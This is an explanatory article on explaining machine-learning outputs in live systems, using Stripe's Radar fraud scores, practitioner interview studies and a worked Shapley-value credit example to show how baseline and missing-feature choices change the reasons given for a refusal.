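# Deploying explanations of model outputs in production machine learning systems

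## What it means to explain a model's output in a live system

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rule from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Banks, insurers, hospitals and online platforms run such models on live traffic. Each time a customer pays, applies or posts something, the model returns an output within moments and the organisation acts on it. The learned rule may involve thousands or millions of numbers, so it is hard to tell from the output alone what in the input led to it. Explainable machine learning, often called XAI, develops methods for finding out. A method that works well for an analyst at a desk can fail in a live system, where explanations have to be ready on time, cover cases nobody has examined, and serve people who want them for different reasons.

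### One blocked payment

Stripe, an online payment processor, runs a fraud model named Radar. According to Stripe's documentation page *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar uses hundreds of risk factors to score a payment from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe treats a score of 75 or more as high risk and blocks the payment. A sample record on that page shows a payment that scored 92 and was never sent to the card network, with a message for the merchant, "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky."

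Suppose the payer was an honest hotel guest buying headphones for £180 over the hotel's wifi. At least four people may ask why the payment failed.

An engineer at the payment company wants to know whether the model is working properly. In *How we built it*, Stripe engineer Ryan Drapeau describes an internal table of the features that most raised and lowered a payment's score. Staff use the table to debug support cases.

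The merchant's fraud analyst has to decide whether the block was a mistake and whether to let this customer through next time. Stripe's *Risk insights* describes the panel that analysts see. The panel shows, among other things, whether the cardholder's name matches the email address, how often earlier payments with that address succeeded, and the locations of the billing address, shipping address and internet connection.

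The cardholder trying to buy the headphones learns the least about why the payment was declined. In its list of decline codes, Stripe instructs merchants to present suspected fraud as a generic decline, without further detail. The suggested next step for a generic decline is to contact the card issuer, but the issuer can't explain the decline if the payment never reached the network and it has no record of it.

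A regulator or compliance officer may ask for an explanation months after the model produces an output. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) profiles a card-fraud model at a European retail bank, with figures best read as illustrative. In that profile, compliance staff and regulators need logs that let them reconstruct the reasoning behind any single block. In some fields, the person affected can also demand an explanation. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that US credit law requires specific reasons for a refusal.

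### From features to a decision

A feature is a single input in the form the model receives it, such as the amount, the currency, or the number of payments on this card in the past hour. Engineers compute many features from raw records before passing them to the model. The bank model that Mestre and colleagues describe has 87 features, some of which compare a cardholder's spending over the past hour, day or week with that person's usual pattern.

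The model turns the features into a score, which here estimates risk. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* says a high score "signals elevated risk, not a confirmation of fraud". A separate rule then turns the score into a decision. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as blocking everything that scores 75 or above. Other rules send middling scores to a human reviewer or ask the customer for an extra identity check.

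Why the model returned 92 is therefore a separate question from why the payment failed. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, merchants can change the blocking threshold, so a payment with a score of 70 can go through at one shop and fail at another even though the model did the same thing both times. A block can also come from another source, such as the merchant's own list of barred cards or one of the more specialised models behind Stripe's optional risk controls. For a small subset of payments, Stripe modifies the reported score to measure how well its models perform, and even a perfect explanation of the model would not explain the recorded score for those payments.

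A score is harder to separate from a decision when its recipient nearly always follows it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The EU's Court of Justice held that the data protection rules on automated decisions apply to a credit score from an outside agency if the lender relies heavily on it.

Two kinds of model do most of this scoring. The first is based on the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that leads to a probability. Slides from a talk on fraud scoring at QCon London, a software conference, show a small tree with four ends, at 0.34, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.85. Another slide gives a threshold of 0.52, at which payments that reach three of those ends would count as fraud. Trees are good at capturing cases where one feature's effect depends on another. The slides give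 the example of a large payment, which might be a stronger sign of fraud on a British card than on a card from elsewhere.

One small tree is easy to follow by hand, but an ensemble combines the outputs of too many trees for that to be practical. The bank model above has 250 trees of up to six questions each, so scoring a single payment may take as many as 1,500 questions.

A neural network passes the features through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training sets the weights. Unlike a decision tree, the network has no series of questions that a reader can follow to the output. Language models, which produce text, are very large neural networks. Radar combined a tree ensemble with a neural network until mid-2022, when Stripe moved to a neural network alone. Drapeau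 writes that the team accepted the loss of explainability as a drawback of using such networks.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) put linear regressions and rule sets in this class, and count tree ensembles and deep neural networks as black boxes. A readable fraud model might consist of a few rules such as *block if the card is new to this shop and the amount is over £150*. However, Górski points out that even logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, takes some expertise to follow.

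For a black box, developers run an explanation method after the model has produced its output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes local methods, which deal with the model's behaviour on one input, from global methods, which try to characterise the model as a whole. A global explanation of the fraud model might be that the number of cards used on the same internet connection matters most across all payments. A local one would concern only the hotel guest's payment. The two can differ without either being wrong. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in a credit model overall, yet one applicant's result depends mainly on credit history. Someone who asks about their own payment needs a local explanation, which can take several forms.

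Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. For the hotel payment, with made-up figures, the largest contributions might be: *cards seen on this connection, +38; amount, +9; long history of this email address, −12.* A positive number means the feature raised the score, and a negative number means it lowered it. Many attribution methods divide the credit among features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. The numbers depend on the baseline, which is the reference case the method compares the payment with.

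*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against reading a value like the +38 as a forecast that the score would fall by 38 if the guest switched to another connection. Most attribution methods measure association relative to a reference, and they can predict the effect of an outside change only under assumptions that people rarely state and that rarely hold. Switching connections, for example, would also change the apparent location and perhaps several other features.

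A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, write that an algorithm usually produces one by searching for an altered version of the input that changes the output while staying as similar to the original as possible. Mestre and colleagues give a sample explanation for a blocked card payment, paraphrased here: *the payment would have gone through with an amount under £120 and a merchant in your home country.* When the output being explained is the block itself, a counterfactual depends on the threshold as well as the model. A merchant who raises the threshold therefore changes the counterfactual but not an attribution of the score.

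Explanation by example uses other cases to explain an output. One version retrieves similar cases: *the closest past payments were four confirmed frauds and one ordinary purchase.* Another finds the training examples that most influenced the output: *without these three past frauds in the training data, the score would have been lower.* Similar examples are not necessarily influential, and a payment quite unlike this one can affect its score. Stripe's panel also lists related payments, which share a customer, card or connection. That list may help an analyst spot a thief trying one stolen card after another, but it comes from a search of payment records and doesn't show how the model arrived at 92.

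### A faithful account, a usable reason and a justification

People ask "why" for at least three purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who wants to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation misreports that evidence, the clinician will rely on the wrong grounds. A usable reason lets the recipient act, for example by correcting a wrong entry, challenging the outcome or trying again differently. A justification argues that the decision was right or permissible but, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes in defining the term, it need not describe how the decision came about.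 Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, distinguish explanations, which are the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which are good reasons for it.

In the case of the hotel guest, a faithful explanation, a useful one and a justification would all differ. Suppose the attribution is accurate, and the many cards used on the hotel's connection did push the score over the threshold. Reporting this would be faithful, but the guest can't control what other guests do with their cards. Suggesting that the guest try again on their phone's own connection would be more useful, though it describes nothing the model computed and might not work. The justification is that card testing, in which a thief tries out many stolen cards, produces the same pattern, and a merchant can reasonably accept blocking a few honest customers to stop it. This defends the policy,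 but blocking this guest was still a mistake because they are not a fraudster.

The usefulness of an explanation also depends on what the person wants to do with it. Freiesleben and König use age as an example. Learning that age counted against a loan application does not help a rejected applicant who wants to succeed next time, since nobody can become younger, but it is very useful to one who wants to contest the refusal, because age discrimination may be grounds for a challenge. In this case the faithful explanation is evidence against the decision, and a firm that offered it as a justification would have misunderstood it.

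Support for a justification comes mostly from evidence outside the explanation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates a correct description of what a model computes from grounds for believing its outputs, which come from comparing past outputs with what actually happened. A score of 92 deserves weight if payments with such scores have usually turned out to be fraudulent, and a list of feature contributions cannot establish that. Huang and Grote use the word "justification" only for the use of a model across everyone it affects, and treat challenges to individual decisions separately. This division matters in practice because experts have to vouch for the model's reliability, while the person affected is usually left to find the error in a particular decision. But people also demand justifications of single decisions,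 and a model with a good record over millions of payments can still block one wrongly.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) names XPLAIN, which William Swartout described in 1983, as one of the first systems to separate explanation from justification. The same review warns that a justification can aim simply to persuade. For example, telling users that a system draws on the country's best physicians may win their trust while revealing nothing about the system's limits. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly distinguishes factual, normative and actionable explanations, and adds institutional explanations, which cover who approved the judgment and who supervises it. It holds that providing one kind does not automatically satisfy the need for the others.

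### What a live system adds

Much explanation work begins in a notebook, a document where an analyst runs code step by step and inspects the results. The analyst picks the cases, waits as long as the calculation takes and reruns anything that looks odd. Rawal and colleagues treat explanation in production as a different task whose main requirement is that the calculation must scale.

The bank in Mestre and colleagues' profile scores about 4.2 million payments a day, or nearly fifty a second on average. At the profile's error rates, the model would flag roughly 3,900 of them a day, including about 1,100 legitimate payments whose senders could fairly ask why. The system has only 200 milliseconds to compute the features, score the payment and produce any explanation that has to accompany the score. According to Drapeau, Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and decides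 in under 100 milliseconds.

The model also changes. Stripe's move to a neural network cut training time to under two hours, which makes frequent replacement practical, and fraudsters change their methods too. Even the features of a single payment change, since a count of cards seen in the past hour will be different by evening. Stripe notes that a score computed later may include signals that were not available at checkout. An explanation generated a month later, using the model and data from that time, can therefore accurately describe a different calculation from the one made when the customer tried to pay.

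Firms need to keep records of the feature values, the model version, the threshold in force and any explanation they produced at the time. How long they keep these records matters. Stripe stores its risk insights for up to six months, after which the merchant can no longer open them, and a dispute or an inquiry can easily arrive later than that.

Unlike the notebook's reader, a support agent, cardholder or auditor usually cannot ask the analyst what the numbers mean. Someone who sees "+38" beside the number of cards on a connection needs to know whether it means points of score or percentage points of probability, and what sort of payment the method used for comparison. The developers of a live system have to answer these questions in advance, on the screen or in the letter. They also have to decide how much each reader may see, since detail that helps an honest customer could also help a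 thief.

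## Deciding who the explanation is for and what it must achieve

Before choosing a method, a team should write down who will read the explanation, what question that person has, what they will do with the answer, and how the team will know whether it worked. For the merchant's fraud analyst in the hotel example, the team might write that the analyst has a minute for each blocked payment and wants to know if the block was a mistake. The explanation works if analysts release more honest customers' payments without releasing more fraudulent ones. The cardholder wants to buy the headphones, so for them it works if more honest customers manage to pay after reading it. Even a perfectly accurate attribution could fail to help either the analyst or the cardholder.

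Bhatt and colleagues recommend asking readers what they would need the model to explain "in order to understand, trust, or contest the model prediction". They also advise finding out what readers will do with the explanation. Some only check it once, while others send back corrections that should change the model. Someone then has to collect those corrections and act on them.

*Pitfalls of Explainable ML* (Verma and Dickerson, 2021) gives an example where nobody has planned what the developer should do with an explanation. A model puts a person with a good credit history in the high-risk group, and the explanation names their high credit score as the cause. The developer can see that something is wrong but doesn't know what to change.

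Once the team knows the question, it has far fewer methods to choose from:

| Reader's question | Type of explanation | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Which features raised or lowered this score? | Feature attribution | Checking one case against other evidence |
| What would have had to differ for another outcome? | Counterfactual explanation | Correcting an entry, trying again |
| Which past cases look like this one? | Similar examples | Comparing with known outcomes |
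| Which training examples most affected this output? | Influential examples | Finding bad training data |
| What does the model rely on in general? | Global explanation | Reviewing a model before release |
| Why did this score lead to a block? | Record of the threshold and rules in force | Separating the model's part from the policy's |
| Was the decision right, or allowed? | Justification, drawing on policy, error rates and a review of the case | Defending or reversing the decision |

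An insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted to tell drivers how it had priced people similar to them, but it chose a method unsuited to that goal. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output. The most influential examples were extreme drivers who affected everybody's price but resembled hardly anyone. The calculation was also too slow to use. A simple search for similar drivers would have come closer to what the insurer wanted.

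### What organisations were doing in 2020

Bhatt and colleagues ran two sets of interviews. Fiddler Labs, which sells tools for monitoring and explaining models, led around twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. The data scientists were therefore describing what they hoped explanations would do, and Fiddler had a commercial interest in their answers. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One had a model with 60 features and suspected that five might work as well. Others wanted to know whether a feature that had drifted since launch mattered much to the model, or needed reasons to give customers for underwriting decisions. Financial firms had to put every model through an internal audit and hoped explanations would help with it.

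In the other interviews, roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations described how they had considered or used explanations. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in the field. About half were academic or non-profit, and a third of the interviewees were executives. This sample probably overstates how common explanations were at the time.

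The study tabulates eight deployments. Six used feature attribution, on models for loan repayment, insurance risk, malicious reviews, cash distribution, smile detection and the sentiment of posts. One used counterfactuals for applications to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The last looked for the smallest change to an image that would get it past a content filter. Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution across the study. Engineers were the readers in five deployments, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators were the readers in the other three. None of the listed readers was the person the model had judged.

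Every deployment in the table had a mathematical test of success. For the loan officers, risk analysts and moderators, the test was completeness, which requires the contributions to add up to the model's output, measured from the baseline. Completeness is useful, but an explanation can meet this test without changing any loan officer's decisions. The table lists no measure of whether any reader did better work.

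One firm that explains credit-risk models for financial institutions hoped to show its explanations to borrowers eventually but had not done so. Risk analysts review the Shapley values before a model goes live, and customer support staff can use them to answer a borrower's questions with something roughly like "your age accounted for 55% of the decision."

Several problems kept organisations from giving explanations to the people affected. Explanations often disagreed with what domain experts believed, so some organisations had an expert vet them first. Some of these disagreements arose because models had learned spurious correlations, which are useful for engineers to find but which organisations don't want to send to the people affected. Finding influential training examples took too long for a live response, and realistic counterfactuals were hard to generate. Three organisations raised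 privacy concerns, because explanations can leak information about the model or its training data. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, a problem that better algorithms would not have fixed.

### What has changed since

Feature attribution still dominates, and most explanations still seem to stay inside the organisation. Estimates of how many organisations use explanations in production depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one of 42 interviewees reported doing so. Reported use is much higher in regulated finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. According to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on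 AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 81% of respondents using AI employed some explainability method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. Both results can be true, since a firm may count a method that an analyst runs once before release.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used after-the-fact explanation methods, 71% of whom had used feature attribution. About 62% named machine learning researchers and practitioners as an audience, half named experts in other fields, and 29% named non-experts (respondents could name more than one). Only six worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about live systems.

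For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies. Data scientists there used Shapley values and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case, to explain models to technical and legal readers. Seven of the 14 practitioners said their target audience was end users, but five of those seven had no standard practice for explaining models to them. The most common challenge, named by ten practitioners, was communicating with non-technical people.

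In at least one industry, news, the reasons for withholding explanations have changed. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product staff at nine news organisations. No organisation reported using explanation algorithms, although one interviewee thought the engineers "probably use everything". Three had dashboards for editors, some of which track diversity and coverage. Tracking these helps a team defend the system's overall behaviour but does not explain why a particular reader got a particular article.

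The interviewees' doubts about explaining recommendations to readers mostly concerned demand and control. At one organisation, only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Another interviewee worried that explanations would prompt complaints from readers who had none. These are reasonable grounds for not explaining a list of articles, but poor grounds for not telling a borrower why their loan was refused.

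Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers working with language models. Most wanted explanations so they could justify outputs to somebody else. SHAP and LIME were the most common methods, and 11 of the 15 found their methods insufficient for their goals.

So the 2020 pattern broadly holds, but nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of responsible AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments. Recruitment is also a problem. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get their 15 interviews, and people with nothing to report may be the most likely to decline.

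### Using a model that people can read

A team can avoid much of this difficulty by using a model that needs no separate explanation. Lenders have long used scorecards, which award fixed points for each attribute of an applicant and compare the total with a cut-off. Additive models are more flexible. They learn a curve for each feature and add up the heights of the curves at the applicant's values. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees and can include terms for selected pairs of features. In all of these models, the contributions to the score are steps in the calculation, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

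Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for such models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A court or lender that uses both the model and the explanation therefore has two possible sources of error. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. She holds that careful work on tabular data with meaningful features usually produces a readable model that does about as well as a complex one.

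The first argument works best against methods that imitate a model with a simpler one. A feature attribution reports one defined quantity about one output, which software can compute exactly in some cases, so it doesn't have to reproduce the model. But the reader still has to know what the quantity is, which is a lot to expect of a borrower.

Both sides of the debate over whether readable models are less accurate are more confident than the evidence warrants. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas in which some readable finance models performed very well at little cost. Practitioners often report the opposite. Many of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said that readable models tend to perform worse, and five of Habiba and colleagues' 14 described a tension between accuracy and simplicity. These practitioners' reports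 are impressions from people working on different kinds of data.

One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees described a black-box model in Asia that scored customers on data such as app logins and cash machine use. The model helped a bank expand its credit card base by 40%. But the bank had also started using new data, and the interview includes no comparison with a scorecard built on the same data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the black-box model.

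A team can train both kinds of model on its own data and measure the difference without settling the general dispute. The illustrative bank in the previous section flags about 1,100 legitimate payments a day. If a readable model caught the same amount of fraud but flagged a tenth more legitimate payments, it would wrongly flag about 110 more payments a day. The bank could weigh those extra flags against giving clearer answers to all the customers whose payments are flagged.

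Often no readable model is available. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but accept that language models and many other modern systems have no known readable form. A driver-monitoring company in Bhatt and colleagues' study has a partial solution. It uses deep networks to detect yawns or closed eyes in video, then feeds those results to a simple model that judges drowsiness. Anyone can see that yawns led to the simple model's judgement, but not why the network detected a yawn. One news organisation avoided the problem by not personalising its recommendations, and its engineer no longer considered explainability a hard requirement.

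Results from a readable model can still be hard to explain to end users. Nine further respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey used only readable models. Seven of them said these models had helped significantly, compared with 44% of the 34 respondents who used after-the-fact methods, but three of the nine still had trouble explaining results to end users. A readable model can also make unjustified decisions.

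For consequential decisions on tabular data, teams should build a readable model first and use a complex one only if its advantages justify it. Regulation may also require a readable model, which is why an interviewee in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* chose one. Two of Evite and colleagues' interviewees believed that European banking authorities ban black boxes from decision-making, but a bank should check this with its supervisor before designing around it.

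### How projects go wrong

Some teams build explanations without a reader in mind. Executives at some of the organisations Bhatt and colleagues studied wanted explanations to satisfy company AI principles, and explainability sometimes became a checkbox. A consultant who certifies financial systems told Evite and colleagues that a system without explainability would not get approval. If approval is the only aim, almost any chart will do, so teams will choose the method that is easiest to install. Just over half of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% cited rigorous research. Interviewees in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) commonly used SHAP because it was open-source and easy to use, even though they knew the criticisms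 of it. A team can catch this problem early by asking which decision would change if the explanation came out differently.

Other teams build one explanation and send it to everybody. A data scientist in Evite and colleagues' study showed SHAP plots to a business team used to regression coefficients, and "the business would not understand it". The data science team eventually sorted the features by hand into those with a rising, falling or more complicated effect. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), industrial experts skipped the attribution breakdown and went straight to the recommendation. They also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". Adding text doesn't solve this for everyone. In a seven-person test in *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay readers rated SHAP charts with written explanations easier to understand, while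 readers with domain expertise saw little difference and wanted something shorter.

A single record can still serve several readers if each gets a different level of detail. The certification consultant gives the end user a line such as "no, because your balance is too low" and reserves the technical steps behind that answer for developers and auditors.

Treating experts' intuition as the correct answer is the hardest mistake to notice. Many organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study considered an explanation successful when it was close to what an expert expected, and 44% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents checked correctness against expert knowledge. This confuses whether the explanation matches the model with whether the model is using sensible evidence. If a fraud model relies on a broken feature, a faithful explanation will look wrong to an expert, and a team that rejects it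 for that reason loses a warning about the feature. A false explanation that looks sensible will pass the same check. The credit-risk firm found that LIME's results clashed with human intuition. Its suspicion may have been right, but separate research gave better evidence by tracing LIME's instability to its random sampling.

Experts are more reliable when they judge outputs. At one of the news organisations, the recommender paired a report of arson attacks at a synagogue with an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors told the engineers that this might be inappropriate. The editors could object without knowing which features had produced the pairing, but the engineers would need to know that to prevent similar pairings.

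## Choosing the method's settings: baseline, missing features and the output explained

A team using feature attribution must also decide what to compare each case with, what the model should receive in place of a missing feature, and which of the system's outputs to explain. Software packages have defaults for most of these settings, so a team can easily choose them without noticing. In the small credit model below, changing one setting changes the main reason given for a refusal.

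### The Shapley formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average extra profit from adding that person to each possible group of colleagues. In a machine learning model, the features take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit:

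$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. For each $S$, the formula multiplies the change in output from adding $i$ by the group's weight, then sums the results. The weight is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding feature $i$ when the features are added in random order.

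The most important property of these values is that they add up to the output minus the baseline output. A feature that never changes $v$ gets a value of zero, and two features that always add the same amount get equal values. If a model averages the outputs of two others, its attributions are the averages of their attributions.

Shapley's rule is the only one with all these properties for a given $v$, and people often cite this uniqueness as a reason to use SHAP. But $v$ depends on how one defines the model's output when some features are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different definitions give very different attributions. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any particular one.

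### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

Score = 700 − 10U − 20M − 5UM + 2Y

U is credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, measured in tens of percent. M is the number of missed payments and Y is years of credit history. The 5UM term means that a missed payment lowers the score more when the applicant is using more of their credit. An applicant with U = 8, M = 2 and Y = 3 scores 506. The pass mark is 620, so the lender refuses the loan.

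The lender could compare this person with an average applicant (U = 3, M = 1, Y = 10), who scores 655, or with a typical applicant just above the pass mark (U = 7, M = 0, Y = 4), who scores 638. In either case, the software scores hybrids that take some values from the refused applicant and the rest from the baseline:

| Values taken from the refused applicant | Score, rest from average applicant | Score, rest from applicant just above the pass mark |
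|---|---|---|
| None | 655 | 638 |
| U | 580 | 628 |
| M | 620 | 528 |
| Y | 641 | 636 |
| U and M | 520 | 508 |
| U and Y | 566 | 626 |
| M and Y | 606 | 526 |
| All three | 506 | 506 |

Against the average applicant, adding the refused applicant's utilisation changes the score by −75 if it arrives first (580 − 655), −100 if it arrives after missed payments (520 − 620), −75 after history (566 − 641) and −100 after both (506 − 606). With three features the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the attribution for utilisation is −25 − 16.7 − 12.5 − 33.3 = −87.5. The same steps give the other values:

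| Feature | Against average applicant | Against applicant just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −87.5 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −47.5 | −115 |
| Years of history | −14 | −2 |
| Total | −149 | −132 |

The main reason is utilisation in one column and missed payments in the other, though the model and the applicant are the same. The applicant just above the pass mark also uses most of their credit, so utilisation explains little of the gap between the two people. Both columns add up exactly, so both pass the completeness test that Bhatt and colleagues found in use for loan officers, and a team can't use that test to choose between them.

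The first column explains why this person scored below average. The second explains why this person failed when others narrowly passed, which is closer to what a refused applicant usually wants to know. Neither column shows the applicant how to get the loan. Cutting utilisation to the average of 30% would raise the score by 100 points rather than 87.5, but the applicant would still fail with 606. With no missed payments and everything else unchanged, the applicant would score 626 and pass.

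### Choosing the baseline

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested how much this choice matters in a larger model, using simulated credit records, in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then by how similarly the model's trees treated them to the applicant. The leading reason for refusal changed for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison mattered more than the model's errors. The exact figure would differ for a real lender.

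Their most pronounced case was an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available credit. The randomly chosen applicants also used 53% on average, so delinquency was the leading reason. The similar applicants all had delinquencies but used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the leading reason. US credit rules describe comparisons both with applicants near the passing score and with all applicants, so the lender has to choose between them. It should choose before seeing the results and use the same rule for everyone, so that it can't pick whichever comparison gives the reason it would rather state.

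An all-zeros baseline is simple to set up but can be meaningless. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe two versions of the same linear model, one that codes male as 0 and one that codes it as 1. For the same man, gender gets an attribution of 0 in the first version and −10 in the second, even though the outputs are identical. An average baseline avoids this problem in linear models, but it may represent a person who is half male and half female.

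Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a loan applicant's baseline could copy the applicant's own values for anything they can't change, such as age. In the worked example, giving the average applicant three years of history reduces the attribution for history to zero and leaves the others unchanged. But copying age would mislead someone who suspects age discrimination, because age would get zero attribution however heavily the model relied on it. For a bias audit, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) takes its baseline from the group with the higher success rate, since the auditor wants to know whether a candidate would have fared differently in that group.

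Comparing two people's attributions requires a shared baseline. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives an example in which two applicants have incomes of 60 and 62 and the model treats income identically for both. If a team measures each income from the baseline for the applicant's group, 50 for the first and 55 for the second, the attributions are in the ratio 10 to 7, and income appears to help the higher earner less. With a shared baseline of 50, the ratio is 10 to 12.

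Many teams replace the single baseline with background data, a set of real cases. The software in effect calculates attributions against each case and averages them. If the background data contained only the two comparison applicants above, the averages would be −51.25 for utilisation, −81.25 for missed payments and −8 for history. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend choosing these cases to fit the question. They also recommend reporting confidence intervals, because software usually works from a small sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background samples can give different explanations of the same output. A larger sample reduces that variation but doesn't correct for sampling from the wrong group of people.

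### What replaces a missing feature

The hybrids in the worked example are all plausible people, but a hybrid that takes its card balance from one person and its credit limit and utilisation from another may have figures that contradict each other. The model will still return a score for such a record, though nothing in its training data resembled it.

The conditional method avoids impossible records by filling each gap only with values that occur alongside the features already present. This is hard with real data because exact matches are rare. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, hardly anybody is exactly 5.879 feet tall. A team therefore has to accept approximate matches or train another model to estimate the missing values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that with exact matching, if all of a person's values are unique in the data, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever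 the model does.

The two methods also differ in what counts as a contribution. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model recommends hiring all men and no women, regardless of how well they lift. In the firm's data, everyone who lifts well is male. For a man who lifts well, the method that fills in missing features from the background data without regard to the features present gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. The conditional method gives 0.05 to each, because knowing that someone lifts well is enough to tell that he is male.

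Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each method suits a different purpose. An explanation that is true to the model credits only the features the model uses. They tested this on loans from the lending site LendingClub by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the method that ignores correlations. This result was nearly inevitable because, in a linear model, that method ranks features by how much the output changes when they move to the average. Still, that ranking is the relevant one when someone asks what a lender's model did with their application.

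Staying true to the data makes most sense when the model is only a means of studying something else. In the same paper, the researchers used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A model that selects a few features may pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional method spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. It can also reveal that a model is using other features as a stand-in for one the team deliberately excluded, such as sex.

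The same behaviour can mislead an auditor into thinking that the model uses the excluded feature directly. When Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, the conditional method still credited all seven. To explain a decision about one person, a team should therefore use a method that credits only the features the model uses. If it uses the conditional method to look for stand-ins for an excluded feature, it should label the results as associations in the data.

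Tree software may make this choice by default. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes path-dependent SHAP, which fills in missing features using the number of training cases that reached each node of a tree. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify it as an approximation of the conditional method, so two runs labelled "SHAP" can differ in whether they allow credit for a feature the model doesn't use.

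Readers' preferences are a poor guide to choosing these settings. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. Participants found explanations clearest when the software drew each missing value independently, which creates some of the least realistic combinations of feature values. The conditional version made them more confident, but no version reliably made their decisions more accurate.

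### Which output to explain

Many credit and fraud models calculate log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default or fraud. They convert these to a probability, which is compared with a threshold to make a decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021) show in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that explanations of these three outputs can differ on which feature matters most and even on whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

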